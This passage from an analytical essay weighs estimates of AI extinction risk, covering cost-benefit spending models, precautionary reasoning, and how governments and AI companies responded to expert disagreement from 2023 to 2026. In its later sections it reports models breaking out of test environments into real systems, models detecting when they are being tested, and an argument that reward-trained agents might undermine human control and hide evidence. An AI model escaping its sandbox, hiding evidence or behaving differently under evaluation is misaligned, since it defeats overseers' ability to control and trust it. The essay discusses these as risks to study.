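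Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk of 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or the spending reduced it too little.

The table below shows the results of solving Jones's baseline equation with the survey estimates. The middle column uses his assumption that the whole risk falls in the next ten years. But the estimates cover much longer periods, so the last column spreads each risk evenly, to 2100 for the superforecasters and over 100 years for the researchers.

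| Estimate | Best yearly spending if the whole risk falls within ten years | Best yearly spending this decade if the risk is spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 5% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% (AI researchers' median) | 33% of GDP | 8% of GDP |
| 16% (AI researchers' mean) | 44% of GDP | 21% of GDP |

Using the researchers' mean instead of their median raises the best level of spending by a third in the middle column and more than doubles it in the last. Timing matters even more at 5%, where spreading the risk over a century cuts the best level by three-quarters. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because safety research done now could also reduce the danger in later decades.

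The amount worth spending also depends on whether the spending works, because Jones's equation multiplies the size of the risk by the share of it that money can remove. If the danger is ten years off, a 5% risk justifies no spending if money could remove only a fiftieth of it, while a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP if money could remove half. A government could not learn which of these cases it is in from better surveys of the size of the risk.

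Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argues this point further in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He notes that the deaths from Covid-19 and the costs of preventing them were clear, while it is uncertain what spending on AI risk would achieve. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. He puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, which makes it hard to see how anyone could usefully spend 16% of GDP on making AI safe.

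Jones puts more weight on the conclusion that spending should rise than on the specific figure. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact amount to spend but it was far above current spending. Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that even with risks of around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger completely, which sets an upper limit on what real measures are worth. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the vast number of people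 who might live in the future.

Jones had earlier asked whether AI is worth the risk at all. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) assumes that successful AI would make the economy grow much faster, but that using it carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The 2023 working paper calculates the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. This limit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the limit is 35%. Under two assumptions that Jones considers more standard, the limit is 4.9% or 1.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise those two limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more.

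Longer lives change the result far more than extra wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the two stricter limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%.

At the 4.9% limit in Jones's model, the median researcher's estimate of 5% is roughly break-even, and the mean estimate of 16% is a clear reason to stop. If AI would double lifespans, both risks are acceptable. But Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds that option, along with growth from sources other than AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

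### Precaution and very small probabilities

All these calculations need a probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has spent two decades studying what governments should do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each is, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued for taking precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. His reasons were that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that uncertainty calls for different treatment from a risk of known size. In his later book *Averting Catastrophe*, he says governments may sometimes need the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare applies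 the same reasoning to AI and points out that governments already regulate dangers they can't fully quantify, such as pandemics and genetic modification.

This directly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if nobody can put a number on the danger, a government need not treat it as zero.

But maximin has serious problems, which Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Removing the worst case might be very costly or dangerous, sacrifice large benefits or even "miracles", or create new uncertain risks. All three could apply to AI. A country that halted its own research might lose cures for major diseases and leave the field to a less careful rival, which could cause the same catastrophe. Maximin gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case.

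Lashkari mentions a compromise called ambiguity aversion. Officials would decide which probabilities are credible, then judge each policy by the credible probability that makes it look worst. If they accepted anything from 1% to 16%, they would judge unrestricted development by the 16%. This is the clearest formal argument for giving high estimates extra weight. But if the main fear about an expensive restriction is that it will prove wasteful, they would judge it by the 1%. Somebody would also still have to decide which estimates are credible.

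Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. Similarly, if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

Some philosophers respond by ignoring such chances altogether. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. It is hard to decide how small is small enough, and Petra Kosonen compares several proposed thresholds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore it. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though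 he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* takes the opposite side. It describes a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson accepts that choosing the research seems absurd, even fanatical, but argues that rejecting it leads to worse problems. If you always accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize, a long enough series of such trades leaves you with a minuscule chance of something enormous. To avoid that, you have to refuse one of the trades, although each seems attractive by itself. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes have to let their choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

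He doesn't trust our intuitions about small risks either. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Both 5% and 10% are far too large for this dispute to matter. A 5% risk is 500 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times as large. Jones's results don't depend on infinite or astronomical losses, because his baseline counts only people alive today. The main weakness of the 5% figure is that it may be wrong, and Pascal's problem would return if the true risk were one in many millions and someone offset that low probability by counting trillions of future lives.

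Even if the risk of catastrophe is large, any one person's chance of preventing it may be tiny. Kosonen considers this the strongest of the arguments she examines for ignoring the risk, but it fails when many people can act together. If everyone declines to help because their own contribution is unlikely to matter, they fail to prevent a disaster they could have prevented as a group. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes a similar point about crossing the road. Failing to look both ways once adds a risk of perhaps eight in a million, but few people would recommend never looking. A government that could cut a 5% risk by a quarter would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points, which is still 125 times Buffon's threshold.

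## What governments and AI companies did with divided opinion, 2023 to 2026

Governments have mostly avoided choosing between the median and the high estimates. Their documents on AI catastrophe either describe the disagreement in words or set rules that depend on what an AI system can do. Scientists and company staff have been much more willing to give numbers, and in September 2026 one of their estimates alarmed the public.

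### Official documents without odds

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Several hundred AI researchers signed it, agreeing that the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

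The sentence gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. That made it easier to collect signatures, but it also lets people cite the statement in support of views that many signatories may not hold. For example, Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote it just before arguing that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods.

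Later in 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and warned that expert opinion can't replace research.

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides experts into three camps on "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this is implausible within the next several years, some think it is likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but would be severe enough to deserve attention. The report gives no percentages and does not indicate how many experts are in each camp. Despite its faults, ESPAI does show how many researchers are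 worried and how much.

The choice of advisers may help explain the missing number. The senior advisers included Hinton, who gives odds of 10–20%; Narayanan, who thinks governments shouldn't use such odds; and Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 ESPAI survey.

The second edition is similar. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that experts' views on loss of control still "vary widely". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, but these are about what AI will be able to do by 2030. They also judge, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recounts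 that in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Neither incident was a loss of control in the sense above, because both companies could still intervene.

Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Bengio describes a partial solution, which is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which precautions. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models.

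This approach makes the dispute over odds less important. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can agree that a model able to help a novice build a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. But the approach works only if tests detect the dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss that ability.

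California made part of this approach law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

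The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do about it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and it doesn't order a company to stop if the risk is high. Since 50 deaths are enough for a risk to count as catastrophic, a legislator could support the law while thinking that extinction by AI is impossible.

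### The odds that public figures give

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collect some of the best-known estimates. The table adds dates and a few other public statements.

| Person | Date | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair of the international report | July 2023 | About 20% chance of catastrophe |
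| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | February 2025 | 20% chance of "annihilation" |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | April 2026 | No figure, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute | June 2023 | No figure; argued in a public debate that AI is not an existential threat |

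Averaging these estimates would make little sense. "Really, really badly" covers much more than extinction, and most of the statements have no deadline. The list also depends on whom journalists choose to quote. Scribner includes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who says 99.99%. If Hinton is counted at 15%, adding Yampolskiy to the first four people would raise their mean from 20% to 36% and leave the median at 20%.

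Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is "just making a wild guess". In April 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but usually quoted 10–20% to take account of people he knew who thought it was lower. His public figure is therefore already a kind of average, and a government that pooled it with his colleagues' estimates would count their views twice.

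In 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If he is right, the median and high estimates have the same implication for policy. But his argument leaves out AI's possible economic benefits. A 1% risk is below all the limits Jones calculated for acceptable risk from a technology that greatly speeds up growth.

LeCun argues on engineering grounds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that people will choose the goals of the systems they build, and that safety will improve step by step, as it did with jet engines. He also thinks language models are too limited to lead to human-level AI. AI's progress since 2023 has weakened that last argument more than the others.

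The best reply to his point about goals comes from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work (making AI do what people intend) at OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, notes that developers train AI agents to maximize reward. An agent trained that way might undermine human control and hide the evidence, and he thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. So developers may choose the reward but not the goal the agent ends up with.

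Mitchell doubts that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would be foolish enough to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly worded goal. The usual response is that a system could understand exactly what people meant and still not be motivated to do it. Like van Erven, she thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but that doesn't affect how large the risk is.

### The warnings of 2026

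In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They gave no probability of catastrophe but warned of "a real risk" that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than anyone can understand or control.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research. They did not yet ask for a slowdown, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Developing these tools would be much less disruptive than a halt, so it could be worth doing even if the risk is well below the researchers' median estimate.

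On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, and his admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

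Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the next day. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the one-year risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He may not have raised his estimate, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio.

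He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That part of his reasoning is much easier to check. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by late 2027, that will be some evidence for the view that it will take decades, though it won't refute his forecast.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research that the chance that AI could lead to human extinction is 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post reported his remarks in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

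### How much an insider's estimate is worth

Axios' reporters argue that it would be reckless to dismiss people who see AI models before the public does. Inside knowledge is good evidence about how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence produced by AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic's staff, like the public, have never seen such a system.

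Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more worried. This may be because they know more, but many of Anthropic's leaders were probably worried long before the current models existed, since its founders left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more safety-minded.

Critics suspect a commercial motive behind such warnings. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and frightening claims can make a product sound powerful or encourage rules that suit large companies. This theory doesn't fit Coxon well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. A commercial motive also can't explain the median estimate of 5% from thousands of AI researchers, many of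 whom have no stake in these companies. Skeptics can have commercial interests too, as LeCun does through his own company.

Giving up money is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave no proof and no specific examples that regulators could act on. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Bengio and colleagues had published evidence in February for one of his more concrete claims, that models detect when people are testing them.

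In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) makes the fair objection that people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI.

Others point to earlier alarms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was months away. But three years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against a 10% risk per decade. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance of getting through three years unharmed would be 97%.

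A bigger problem is that the insiders' estimates aren't independent. Christiano, Amodei and Coxon have all worked at OpenAI, and most of those giving warnings rely on the same argument about AI that improves itself. If ten colleagues reach 10% by the same reasoning, a pooling rule counts one argument ten times. It also overcounts sceptics who all rely on LeCun's argument.

Christiano suggests judging AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a better standard. Insiders would help governments more by getting test results and incident reports published than by offering more estimates of the odds of catastrophe.

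### What politicians and companies did next

President Donald Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. His tone changed more than his policy. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has tied his position to competition with China, and expert estimates of the odds of catastrophe, whether 5% or 20%, have had no visible influence on it.

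Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like SB 53, the bill covers systems based on what they can do. But a ban would also give up most of the benefits of advanced AI, so the case for it depends far more on the size of the risk than the case for publishing safety plans does. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

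The companies' leaders also said they wanted to slow down. Amodei published an essay in September urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

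Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Two weeks earlier, Christiano had told Patel that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Someone with a much lower p(doom) could accept both men's reasons, since a company with weak security has reason to fix it whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 25%.

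Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. If the estimate is right, almost all the benefit has to come from the security and alignment work that Anthropic finishes before January.
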